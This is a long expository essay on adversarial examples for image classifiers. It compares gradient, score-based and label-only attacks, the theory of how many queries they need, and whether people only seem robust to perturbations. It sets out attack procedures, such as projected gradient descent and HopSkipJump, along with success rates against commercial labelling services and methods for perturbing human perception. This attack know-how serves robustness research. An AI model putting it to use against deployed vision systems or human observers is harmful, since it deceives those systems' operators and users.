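# Why human perception is hard to attack with optimization

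## What attackers of networks can do that attackers of people cannot

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly, using a deliberate search, so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it. Researchers had found such inputs for simple spam filters by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025). Interest grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the same weakness in deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. People often cannot tell the altered image from the original, and they still name the object correctly when the network mislabels it.

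Many researchers concluded from this contrast that human vision has a robustness that networks lack. But attackers find the altered pictures by running a search on the network itself, and nobody has run a comparable search on a person. People might resist such attacks because their visual system represents images better, or they might only appear to resist because no attacker has been able to search properly for images that fool them.

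### The definition, and two ways to measure a change

Let f be a classifier, which takes an image x and returns a label. To the classifier an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in a grey image and three per pixel in a colour one, running from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Suppose that f labels x correctly. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give the usual definition: x + δ is an adversarial example if

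f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. This attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label t beforehand and needs f(x + δ) = t. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the target label and looked for the smallest δ that produces it, instead of setting a budget.

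The bars around δ stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. Most of this literature uses one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. If an attacker moves every pixel of a four-pixel grey image by 0.01, the L-infinity size is 0.01 and the L2 size is √(4 × 0.01²) = 0.02. If the attacker instead moves only one pixel, by 0.02, the L2 size is still 0.02 but the L-infinity size doubles to 0.02. An L-infinity limit therefore allows a faint change everywhere, while an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one spot.

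In real images, small changes to each number can add up to a large L2 size. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 0.01 gives an L2 size of about 3.9. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an L2 size of 1.73. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) use this single-pixel change as a yardstick in their work on monkeys, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*.

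The definition of an adversarial example allows the change to be visible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) insist on this point in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, because a person who gives a new answer has perceived something different, so requiring an invisible change would rule out human adversarial examples by definition. The change has to cause a mistake, and they take the correct answer to be the label that people gave the unaltered image.

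### A gradient attack, step by step

Training a network means adjusting its internal parameters, θ, to lower a quantity called the loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. An attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, do this with projected gradient descent, which repeats one update:

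new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, α is a small step size, and Π brings the result back inside the budget. The following example applies this to the four-pixel image.

1. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss.
2. The attacker runs the calculation backwards (backpropagation), which yields a slope for every pixel. Say these are +0.3, −0.1, +0.7 and −0.2, so that brightening the first pixel raises the loss and brightening the second lowers it.
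3. Keeping only the signs, the attacker moves each pixel by α. With α = 0.004 the image becomes 0.204, 0.496, 0.504, 0.796.
4. The attacker clips whatever has left the budget. With ε = 0.01 and unchanged signs, a third step would carry the first pixel to 0.212, and Π returns it to 0.210.
5. The loop runs until the loss stops rising. The attacker can then begin again from another random point within the budget and keep the most damaging result.

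In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen label. Taking a single step of full size, α = ε, gives the older fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). In the paper's best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

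Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how small changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's output. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each pixel by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, every shift increases the total. The total rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the same shift per pixel has a larger effect on images with more pixels. On a simple classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, shifts of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

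Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If the weights are of similar size, its typical effect grows only with √n, so in an image of 150,528 numbers the aligned perturbation moves the total nearly 400 times as far as a random one. The damage depends on the direction of the change, which an attacker needs information about the target to find.

### Four advantages, and what a person offers instead

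The procedure above relies on four conditions so common in machine learning that papers seldom mention them: the attacker has gradients, queries are cheap, the attacker can reset the target's state, and the target does not change. Wichmann and Geirhos write that human perception "is stochastic, sequence dependent and does not provide gradients", which rules out three of these conditions but does not address the price of queries.

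One backward pass through a network gives the attacker a gradient of 150,528 slopes, one for each input value, while a person gives only a button press. Participants in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) had six buttons, for two categories with three degrees of confidence each. That is fairly generous by the standards of the field, but each answer still carries at most 2.6 bits. People presumably have such slopes too, in the sense that some changes would sway a person more than others, but no instrument can measure them. Elsayed and colleagues give this lack of access as the reason that standard attack methods do not seem applicable to people.

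Attackers can query a network far more often than they can question people. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images to check that they had not missed an unusually bad perturbation. A search without gradients also needs many queries. Reznik and colleagues used an evolutionary method to build images on which two networks disagree, and each run could test 22 candidates in each of 500 generations, or up to 11,000 images. Their human participants completed 203 trials in about 20 minutes at $12 an hour. At that rate, collecting 11,000 answers to make one picture would take 54 sessions, or about 18 hours, and about $217 in wages. The whole experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, collected 10,080 judgements, fewer than a single full-length search would require, and the researchers had launched 2,688 searches to make the images.

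**The attacker can reset a network's state.** A standard image classifier keeps no trace of the previous picture, so the attacker can feed it x and then x + δ from exactly the same starting condition and attribute any difference in output to δ. A person's response to x + δ depends partly on having just seen x. Experimenters can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. When Guo and colleagues recorded from monkeys, they shuffled the order of presentation so that an average of 25 minutes separated a clean image from its altered version.

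A network's parameters stay fixed after training, so what an attacker learns from the first query still holds at the millionth. People give different answers to the same image within a single session, and over longer periods they also learn and tire. (Reznik and colleagues showed each participant 30 images twice, partly to catch careless responding, a check that works only because some inconsistency is normal.) This variability undermines the definition of an adversarial example, because for a person f(x) is a set of probabilities over labels rather than a single label. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that δ had an effect, and the attacker has to pay for repeated trials to find out.

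### Levels of access

Attackers of networks do not always have all of these advantages, and researchers have long sorted attacks by what information the attacker can get from the target. The order below follows NIST and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017).

| Level of access | What the attacker gets | How the search works |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Structure, parameters, exact gradients | Follow the gradient |
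| Scores | A probability or score for each category | Nudge the image, compare scores, estimate the gradient |
| Hard labels | The chosen category only | Find where the label flips and move along that boundary |
| Transfer only | No answers from the target during the search | Attack a surrogate model and try the result on the target |

In principle, an attacker has hard-label access to a human observer, or slightly more if the experiment asks for confidence ratings. These ratings are of limited help because human responses vary randomly, and Brendel and colleagues point out that adding randomness to a model severely impedes attempts to estimate its gradient from scores. With few trials and noisy answers, an attacker of people may have to use surrogate models instead.

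Attackers with less access to a network can sometimes do almost as well, if they can make many queries. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack uses only the labels that the network outputs. It begins with an image that the network already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original. Against ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the search took longer than a gradient attack, but it reached a median squared change per pixel value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, close to the 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ of the best gradient attack they tried.

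Attacks transferred from another network are weaker than white-box attacks, which use direct access to the target. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on small photographs in ten categories. It labelled 46% of them correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% when the attacker had no direct access. The second figure alone would have made the network seem considerably more robust than it was.

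### Two explanations and what they predict

According to the access explanation, people seem robust mainly because attackers cannot search their perception effectively, which puts human observers in the position of that second figure. The history of machine learning gives this explanation some support. NIST describes a record of defences that did well against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones, and Brendel and colleagues complain that it is often extremely hard to tell whether a model is robust or the attack was just weak. Human vision has faced only weak attacks compared with the loop above.

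The representation explanation is that people seem robust because their visual representations change little under small perturbations, whoever designs them. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people recognize objects largely by shape, and that tiny changes to pixel values cannot alter a shape or its boundary much. A perturbation with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 can make ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas as a crocodile, and they conjecture that no perturbation of that size would make a person do so. Among networks, representation can matter even when attackers have the same access. Reznik and colleagues list four networks trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations change their answers less. Under a standard battery of strong attacks with a budget of 4/255, about 0.016, the best of them labelled 62.3% of images correctly, down from 79.7% on clean images.

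The two views lead to different predictions about what happens as an attacker's access improves. If people are hard to attack only because attackers have limited access to them, better surrogate models and more trials should keep shrinking the smallest perturbation that reliably changes people's answers, until it is as small as those that already defeat ordinary networks. If the only reason is how people represent what they perceive, that perturbation may shrink for a while, since early attacks are clumsy, but it should level off well above that size, and the perturbations that work should visibly alter the features people use to recognize things.

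A perturbation that works shows that people are at least that sensitive, but a failed search does not show that no such perturbation exists. When a search stops improving, it may have reached the limit of human sensitivity, or the surrogate model may have stopped resembling the person.

The explanations are compatible, and early results suggest a mixture. Guo and colleagues measured responses in the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate pathway for recognizing objects. Recording sites there were roughly ten times less sensitive to small perturbations than units in a standard network, which favours the explanation based on representation. But the effect of their smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as their model of those sites improved, so the earlier measurements had missed much of the sites' sensitivity. In people, Gaziv,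 Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robustly trained networks as surrogates and found perturbations that strongly changed what observers reported, at sizes where researchers had presumed human vision to be insensitive.

That success is hard to attribute to the attacker's access or the observer's susceptibility alone. A robustly trained surrogate gives the attacker better access because it responds to small changes more as a brain does. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) offers evidence of this similarity but makes no claim about how the brain becomes robust. Noise is even harder to classify. It makes the attacker's estimates less accurate, which limits access. But according to *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity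 in Robust Perception* (2021), random variation like that of biological neurons also makes artificial networks more resistant to adversarial perturbations, and it causes the representations of clean and perturbed inputs to overlap. An observer's inconsistency may therefore both hide a weakness from the attacker and reduce it.

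## How many answers a search needs: the theory of optimization without gradients

An attacker with only hard-label access to a network or a person has to work out which way to change the picture from many one-word answers. Mathematicians call this derivative-free optimization, which means finding the lowest point of a function without access to its slopes. Their results quantify the access explanation by showing how many answers a search needs even when the observer has a weakness to find. That number depends mainly on how many independent ways the image can change and how reliable the answers are.

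### A search that uses only labels

A decision-based attack uses only hard-label queries. Deep inside a category, these queries are useless because every small change to the image returns the same label. At the boundary between two categories, some small changes flip the label and others do not, so these attacks move to the boundary and stay there.

Brendel and colleagues did this by trial and error. Their Boundary Attack takes a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original image unchanged, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the network still gets it wrong. On a locally flat boundary about half of the sideways steps stay on the wrong side, so the attack shortens its steps when the share falls well below half. It throws away every failed step, although a failure also carries information about where the boundary runs. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright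 (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to use the failures too. Their method, HopSkipJump, goes like this:

1. Start from an image that the network already gets wrong. For an untargeted attack this can be the original blended with more and more random noise until the label changes; for a targeted attack, any picture of the target category will do.
2. Find the boundary by bisection. Test the image halfway between the original and the wrong one, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the stopping rule in the paper takes about 26 halvings.
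3. Probe. Add B small random changes to the boundary image, one at a time, and record +1 if the network is still wrong and −1 if the correct label returns. Multiply each change by its answer and average the results. The average points roughly straight across the boundary, into the wrong category.
4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the network gets the new image wrong.
5. Bisect back towards the original, which gives a new boundary image, normally closer to the original than the last one. Return to step 3 with more probes: 100 in the first round and 100√t in round t.

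### How good the estimated direction is

The averaging in step 3 works because the answers sort the probes. Take a boundary that is flat near the current image, and let n be the arrow of length 1 that points straight across it into the wrong category, which is the direction a white-box attacker would get from the gradient. Each probe u consists of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where d is the count of numbers in the image. The answer s is +1 when u leans towards n and −1 when it leans away. (HopSkipJump draws its probes from the surface of a sphere, which in many dimensions makes almost no difference.)

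The estimate is the average of s·u over B probes. Along n, every probe contributes the positive amount |u·n|, because the answer turns the negative ones round, and the mean of that amount is √(2/π), about 0.80. In the other d − 1 directions the answer has no bearing on the sign of the probe. The contributions there cancel, apart from a remainder with variance 1/B in each direction and a combined squared length of about d/B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction therefore satisfies

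cos² ≈ (2/π) / (2/π + d/B) = b / (d + b), with b = 2B/π.

A cosine of 1 would be a perfect estimate. If the boundary is flat, an attacker who moves from the original image in a direction with cosine c reaches the boundary after 1/c times the shortest possible distance, so a cosine of 0.5 gives a perturbation twice as large as necessary. A random direction typically has a cosine of 1/√d, which is 0.0026 for an image of d = 150,528 numbers. The perturbation is then nearly 400 times as large as necessary, which matches the disadvantage of random noise in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues.

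For a cosine of 0.5, b has to equal d/3, so B = πd/6. That is about 79,000 probes when d = 150,528 and about 52 when d = 100.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, analysed a similar estimator whose q probes are mutually perpendicular, and proved that its mean squared cosine is (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d. This is an independent check on the formula above, which it matches when q is small. When q is large, the mean squared cosine is somewhat higher because perpendicular probes don't measure overlapping directions, and the number of probes needed falls from 79,000 to about 59,000. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, use the same expression to correct the length of their gradient estimates.

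Better-chosen questions would not help much more. If the attacker knows nothing about a direction beforehand, information theory shows that estimating it with a cosine of at least c to the true direction takes at least ½·log₂(1/(1 − c²)) bits per dimension. For c = 0.5, that is 0.21 bits per dimension, or about 31,000 bits for the full image. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so any method needs at least about 31,000 answers. Random probes need at most three times that many.

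Pure guessing takes far more tries than averaging. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who draws random patterns of plus and minus signs and hopes that one lines up with the gradient. For small images of 3,072 numbers, the paper's guarantee requires about 15 trillion patterns for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. The guarantee is loose, and a direct calculation gives about 47 million. Averaging reaches the same cosine with 49 probes because every answer adds a little information about the gradient.

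These figures are the number of queries needed for one good gradient estimate, but an attack can succeed without one. On a full-size image, HopSkipJump's first 100 queries give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.02. The method takes a step using that estimate anyway, then makes another estimate at the new boundary image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries for untargeted attacks to get as close to the original image as white-box attacks that had the harder task of producing a chosen label.

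### What unreliable answers cost

Now suppose each answer is right with probability p, whatever the probe. A wrong answer reverses the contribution along n, so the mean contribution shrinks from √(2/π) to (2p − 1)√(2/π), while the sideways remainder stays the same size. In the formula, b becomes (2p − 1)²·2B/π, and the number of probes needed for a given cosine grows by a factor of 1/(2p − 1)². If an observer is right 55% of the time, 2p − 1 = 0.1 and the search needs 100 times as many probes, or 7.9 million for the full image and about 5,200 for d = 100. An answer this unreliable carries only 0.0072 bits, so the information limit also rises, to about 4.3 million probes for the full image.

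An attacker estimating a direction needs fewer answers if they ask once about each of many different probes than if they repeat each question until the answer is clear. At p = 0.55, a majority vote needs about 270 repetitions to be right 95% of the time, which brings the total for the full image to roughly 26 million answers. Asking once about each of 7.9 million different probes gives the same cosine. Theorists often repeat questions anyway, because repetition turns an unreliable observer into a nearly perfect one and lets them reuse proofs written for perfect answers.

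Bisection is more sensitive to wrong answers than averaging. One wrong answer sends the search into the half that does not contain the boundary, and no later step corrects the mistake. If an observer were right 90% of the time, all 26 answers would be right in about 6% of attempts.

A constant p describes occasional wrong button presses well, but it poorly describes someone who cannot tell two pictures apart, and HopSkipJump works where telling them apart is hardest. The method also needs very small probes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set their length to the size of the current perturbation divided by d, because longer probes run into the curvature of the boundary and bias the estimate. For a full-size image, each probe is then 150,528 times smaller than the perturbation. A network computes the effect of such a small change exactly, but a person asked about it would be guessing.

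The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described this kind of error in 1927. In his model each stimulus produces an impression that varies at random from one occasion to the next, and the person answers according to the impression of the moment. Applied to the probes, let h be the typical length of a probe, spread evenly over d dimensions, and let σ be the internal noise, expressed as the distance across the boundary that it can mask. The component of a probe along n then has a typical size of h/√d, and the noise competes with that component alone. Working through the same average as before, the number of probes for a cosine of 0.5 becomes

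B ≈ (πd/6) · (1 + dσ²/h²).

A higher dimension d now increases the number of answers needed in two ways. There are more directions to rule out, and a smaller part of each probe points in the direction that matters. Once the second term dominates, the number of answers needed grows with d². The last row of the table assumes probes ten times as long as σ.

| Reliability of the answers | Probes needed, d = 150,528 | Probes needed, d = 100 |
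|---|---|---|
| Always right | 79,000 | 52 |
| Right 55% of the time, whatever the probe | 7.9 million | 5,200 |
| Errors concentrated near the boundary, h = 10σ | 119 million | 105 |

An attacker can reduce the noise term by using longer probes, up to the point where the boundary stops being flat. Nobody can tell from the theory how far that is in people.

Both explanations of human robustness involve σ, which is the variability of the observer's impression divided by the rate at which the impression changes with the image. A noisy observer with a sensitive visual system can have the same σ as a steady observer whose representations barely respond to small changes, and an attacker would need the same number of trials against either. The attacker therefore cannot tell from a failed search of this kind which of the two observers they faced.

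The formula also treats the answers as independent of one another and the boundary as fixed for the whole session. People satisfy neither condition.

### Limits that no method can beat

The figures so far apply to one estimator. Theorists have also studied what the best possible method could do, usually for an observer who compares two options and names the better one. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht set up the problem in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) with people in mind. One of their examples is fitting prescription lenses, where the patient keeps answering "better or worse?". They studied smooth, bowl-shaped functions of d variables, which are about the easiest to minimize, so their lower limits on the number of answers also apply to harder functions.

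When every answer has the same chance of being wrong, their algorithm's remaining error shrinks exponentially in √(T/d), where T is the number of answers. When answers are wrong in the way Thurstone described, no method can guarantee that the remaining error shrinks faster than √(d/T). To guarantee half the remaining error, an attacker then needs at least four times as many answers, however they choose the questions.

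The coarseness of a yes-or-no answer matters surprisingly little. Jamieson and colleagues found the same dependence on T when the observer returns a noisy numerical score, and *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (2017) concludes that compressing noisy scores to one bit leaves the rate almost unchanged. With noisy gradients, however, the error falls as 1/T. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes on the order of 100 noisy gradients, compared with 10,000 noisy scores or comparisons. Confidence ratings may reduce the number of answers an attacker needs by a constant factor, but they don't provide the faster rate that gradients allow.

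Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, established how many comparisons are needed to estimate the gradient itself. Comparisons can be used to estimate how fast the chance of a given answer changes as the image moves, which is proportional to the true gradient. Their estimator averages random probes weighted by the answers. With B comparisons and probes of length h in d dimensions, its variance is at most d²/(4h²B), so shortening the probes makes the estimate noisier, while lengthening them increases its bias. Keeping both sources of error below a permitted error η requires h to shrink in proportion to η, and the number of comparisons then grows as d²/η⁴. If the function's curvature also changes only gradually, the errors from opposite probes largely cancel and the number drops to d²/η³. They proved matching lower bounds, which hold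 even for a method that knows exactly how the observer's error rate depends on the difference between the options.

A search needs far fewer comparisons when the answers are error-free or uniformly reliable. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) gives a method that finds the direction perpendicular to a boundary with about d·log(d/η) error-free comparisons. The method finds d − 1 directions that run along the boundary, which leaves only one direction perpendicular to them all. The paper also proves a lower bound of order d·log(1/η), so the number of comparisons must still grow at least in proportion to the dimension. For someone attacking a person's perception, making the estimate ten times more accurate adds a modest number of comparisons if the answers are error-free, but multiplies the number by 1,000 to 10,000 if the observer hesitates near ties.

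Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes that the chance of a right answer starts rising as soon as two options differ. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, allowed for flatter curves, where answers stay close to chance until the difference is substantial. For well-behaved bowl-shaped functions, their method needs about 1/η² answers when the curve rises in a straight line from the tie and about 1/η⁶ when it rises like a cube. The difficulty also doesn't depend on fine details of the model. The lower bound in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) assumes only that each comparison gives a single random yes or no and that the probability of a yes varies smoothly with the gap between the options.

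When an attacker pools comparisons from many people, even error-free answers may not reveal which direction raises the average value. In an example by Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, one person's value rises steeply along some direction while another's falls gently, so the average rises. If the first slope were gentle and the second steep, the average would fall, but error-free comparisons from both people would be exactly the same, however many the attacker collected. Answers that become less reliable as the two options get closer in value help the attacker here, because the person with the gentler slope makes more errors, which reveals the difference in steepness. This requires everyone's error rate to depend on the gap in value in the same way near ties.

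### Why the choice of search space can matter more than more trials

While the cosine is small, it grows with the square root of the number of trials, so ten times as many participants would only about triple it. Cutting the dimension from 150,528 to 100 reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of about 1,500 if the error rate is constant, and by a factor of more than a million in the last row of the table. Reznik and colleagues' participants completed about 600 trials an hour. At that pace, with answers that are right 55% of the time, searching over the full image would take about 13,000 hours, and the 100-dimensional search would take less than nine.

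To search in fewer dimensions, the attacker fixes k patterns in advance, such as smooth variations in brightness, and varies only how much of each to add. The saving is real only if the patterns can express a direction that matters to the observer. Let c be the cosine between the true direction and its closest match within the chosen space. Then

cos² ≈ c² · b / (k + b),

and no number of trials lifts the result above c. A space of 100 patterns with c = 0.7 needs about 164 error-free probes for an overall cosine of 0.5, still a tiny fraction of 79,000. A space of 100 random patterns has c ≈ 0.026, so the search would quickly find the best direction in a space that contains no good one. A poor choice of space also makes the answers less reliable, because a probe that misses the relevant direction changes the observer's impression less.

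One result seems to make this choice unnecessary. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026) studied functions that vary along only k hidden directions out of d. They proved that the number of answers a simple random search needs depends on k rather than d, even though the search never learns which directions they are. This number is proportional to k/η² when the answers have a constant advantage over chance, and to k²/η⁴ when an observer who also reports confidence becomes unsure near ties. Changes along the other directions don't affect the answers, so they don't hurt the search. But they use up an adversarial attack's perturbation budget, so an attacker who wants a small perturbation still has to find out which components to leave out.

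Attackers of networks can guess a good space to search in several ways. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) assumes that only a few entries of the gradient are large. Among the directions that fit this assumption, it picks the one that agrees best with the answers. Xu and colleagues list attacks that confine the search to low spatial frequencies, the broad, smooth variations in an image. Liu and colleagues name two main bottlenecks, the dimension of the search and the build-up of wrong guesses about the gradient's signs. Their attack takes its starting direction from the frequency content of the image, without using any queries, and then flips the signs of coherent patches at once. Splitting the image into arbitrary blocks works less well, because pixels that should change in opposite directions end up in the same block and cancel each other's effect.

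A surrogate model can shrink the space further, to a single direction. If its gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's true gradient, it is as useful as about 2,400 error-free random probes on a full-size image, or about 240,000 answers from an observer who is right 55% of the time. Ma and colleagues showed that with 150,528 dimensions, a surrogate improves their estimate once its cosine exceeds roughly 0.002. But the attacker has to weight the surrogate's direction correctly. In their example with 3,072 dimensions, 200 random probes alone give a cosine of about 0.20. Replacing one of them with a perfect surrogate direction, and giving it the same weight as the other 199, lowers the cosine to 0.07. Their better method sets the weight by measuring how far away the boundary is along the surrogate's direction. That measurement is another bisection, which takes a few queries on a network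 and many more trials on a person.

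## Attacks on networks when access is cut to a human level

In theory, an attacker who starts with no idea which direction to search needs about 79,000 error-free answers to get one good gradient estimate on a full-size image. Attackers of networks now change labels with far fewer answers because they use rougher estimates and usually have some idea which direction to search. Their results allow a test of the access explanation, in which an attacker of a network gets only the access an attacker of a person would have. The network may then start to look as robust as people do, even though researchers who can inspect it know how fragile it is.

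### What 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels can buy

The attack by Liu and colleagues uses only the labels a network outputs, with no surrogate model. They tested it on 200 photographs per network and changed each pixel value by at most 0.05, about 13 steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. The attack changed ResNet-50's label for 66% of the photographs within 100 queries, 97.5% within 1,000, and all of them within 5,000. Half of them took 39 queries or fewer. ViT-B-32, a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches), took somewhat more queries to fool. Against commercial image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, the attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of photographs, after about 20 queries on average.

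Attacks have improved quickly since HopSkipJump, which needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries in 2019. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, HopSkipJump fooled ResNet-50 on 15% of photographs within 100 queries and on only 21% within 5,000. These figures probably understate how well it works. Xu and colleagues found that it kept improving on Inception-v4, an older network, where the mean L2 size of its perturbations fell from 44.5 at 2,000 queries to 11.7 at 10,000. Their own best attack, which used two surrogate models, reached 9.9 within 2,000 queries.

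All these success rates depend heavily on how large a change the attacker may make. An L2 size of 5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, is 0.013 per value, about a quarter of the 0.05 limit. Under that tighter limit, the attack by Liu and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on only 18% of photographs within 100 queries. The best gradient attack that Brendel and colleagues ran on a ResNet-50 typically needed a change of only about 0.0003 per value. An attacker limited to 100 labels per photograph would therefore see the network withstand, on 82% of photographs, changes nearly 50 times as large as those a gradient attacker needs. According to the access explanation, something like this happens with people, and here it happens with a network that has no special robustness.

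The table converts every limit to a change per pixel value. For the L2 limits this is the root-mean-square change.

| Target and study | Change allowed per value | Surrogates | About 100 queries | About 1,000 queries | About 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues | 0.05 | None | 66% | 97.5% | 100% (by 3,000) |
| ViT-B-32, Liu and colleagues | 0.05 | None | 48% | 92.5% | 100% |
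| Robustly trained WideResNet-50, Liu and colleagues | 0.05 | None | – | 48.5% | – |
| ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues | 0.013 | None | 18% | 44.5% | 63.5% (at 5,000) |
| ViT-B-32, Liu and colleagues | 0.013 | None | 18.5% | 38.5% | 62% (at 5,000) |
| CLIP, Xu and colleagues | 0.032 | None | – | 16% (at 2,000) | 31% |
| CLIP, Xu and colleagues | 0.032 | Two | – | 49% (at 2,000) | 79% |

(CLIP is a network that learned from pictures paired with captions.)

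With the same 1,000 queries, attacks succeeded about half as often against the robustly trained WideResNet-50 in the table as against the standard networks. It was trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The attack success rate rose from 27% at a limit of 0.03 to 86.5% at 0.10, so robust training made the network harder to fool, but larger changes still usually fooled it.

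Limited access probably makes robustly trained networks look more robust than they are, too. Reznik and colleagues list a robustly trained ResNet-101 whose accuracy fell from 71.0% to 42.2% under strong attacks with a budget of about 0.016, a loss of about 40% of its correct answers. The label-only attack on the WideResNet-50 had a 27% success rate with nearly twice that budget. The two networks differ in design and training, so the comparison is rough.

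Targeted attacks, which try to make a network give a label chosen beforehand, are much harder. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) attacked DenseNet-121, another standard network, with changes of up to 0.2 per value, a fifth of the way from black to full brightness. They succeeded on 24.6% of photographs within 1,000 queries and on 40.2% within 5,000. On small photographs in ten categories, at a limit of 0.03, their method succeeded 81% of the time against a standard network after 5,000 queries but 5.7% against a robustly trained one. The best older attack they tried on the robust network succeeded 1.3% of the time, and an evaluator with no other evidence might have called that network practically invulnerable.

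### What attackers know before the first query

An attack that succeeds in 39 queries cannot have learned much about a 150,528-dimensional gradient from the answers, so it must start with most of the information it needs. Liu and colleagues measured how much the starting direction matters on ResNet-50. Random noise has to move each pixel value by 0.36 on average before the label changes, but a move of 0.08 is enough along their starting direction, which they compute from the photograph alone. One version of the attack fooled the network on 20.5% of photographs within the first five queries, before any real search.

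That starting direction came from research with much fuller access to the networks. Liu and colleagues added noise to 1,000 photographs, one spatial frequency at a time, and measured how much the loss of several networks rose. The networks were mostly sensitive to the frequencies at which natural photographs vary most, so the researchers could use the photograph's own statistics instead of the networks. An attacker can't read a loss from a person, so attacking people would require either using the networks' sensitivities, which may be wrong for human vision, or collecting the equivalent measurements trial by trial.

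Surrogate models are another way to bring in outside knowledge, and they help more when they closely resemble the target. Against ResNet-101, Ma and colleagues report a mean L2 size of the perturbation of 37.2 after 1,000 queries for a search without surrogates. One surrogate, the closely related ResNet-50, cut this to 18.4, and four more brought it only to 15.6. Against a Swin Transformer, whose design is quite different, ResNet-50 barely helped in the long run. After 10,000 queries, the mean size was 9.6 with it and 9.9 without any surrogate. Adding a second surrogate, itself a transformer, reduced the mean to 4.9.

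How a surrogate is trained matters at least as much as its design. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports tests in which adversarial images were built on one network and shown to others, without any queries during the search. Seven robustly trained targets labelled 64% of clean images correctly on average. Their accuracy fell to 48% when the attack came from a standard DenseNet-121 and to 10% when it came from a robustly trained one. The choice of surrogate made little difference for eight standard targets, which labelled 29% of images correctly under the standard surrogate's attack and 24% under the robust one's. An evaluator with only standard surrogates would have concluded that the robust networks kept three-quarters of their accuracy under attack. Many early attempts to fool people used images from standard networks and could have misled researchers in the same way.

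Attackers can also search fewer dimensions. An image for Inception-v4 holds 268,203 numbers. Xu and colleagues ran their attack without surrogates in that full space and again with probes confined to 9,408 dimensions. Using the smaller space reduced the mean L2 size of the perturbation from 46.6 to 25.0 after 2,000 queries and from 9.3 to 3.9 after 10,000, close to the 3.1 reached with two surrogates in the full space. In targeted attacks, the mean size after 20,000 queries was 7.4 in the smaller space, compared with 12.3 with the surrogates.

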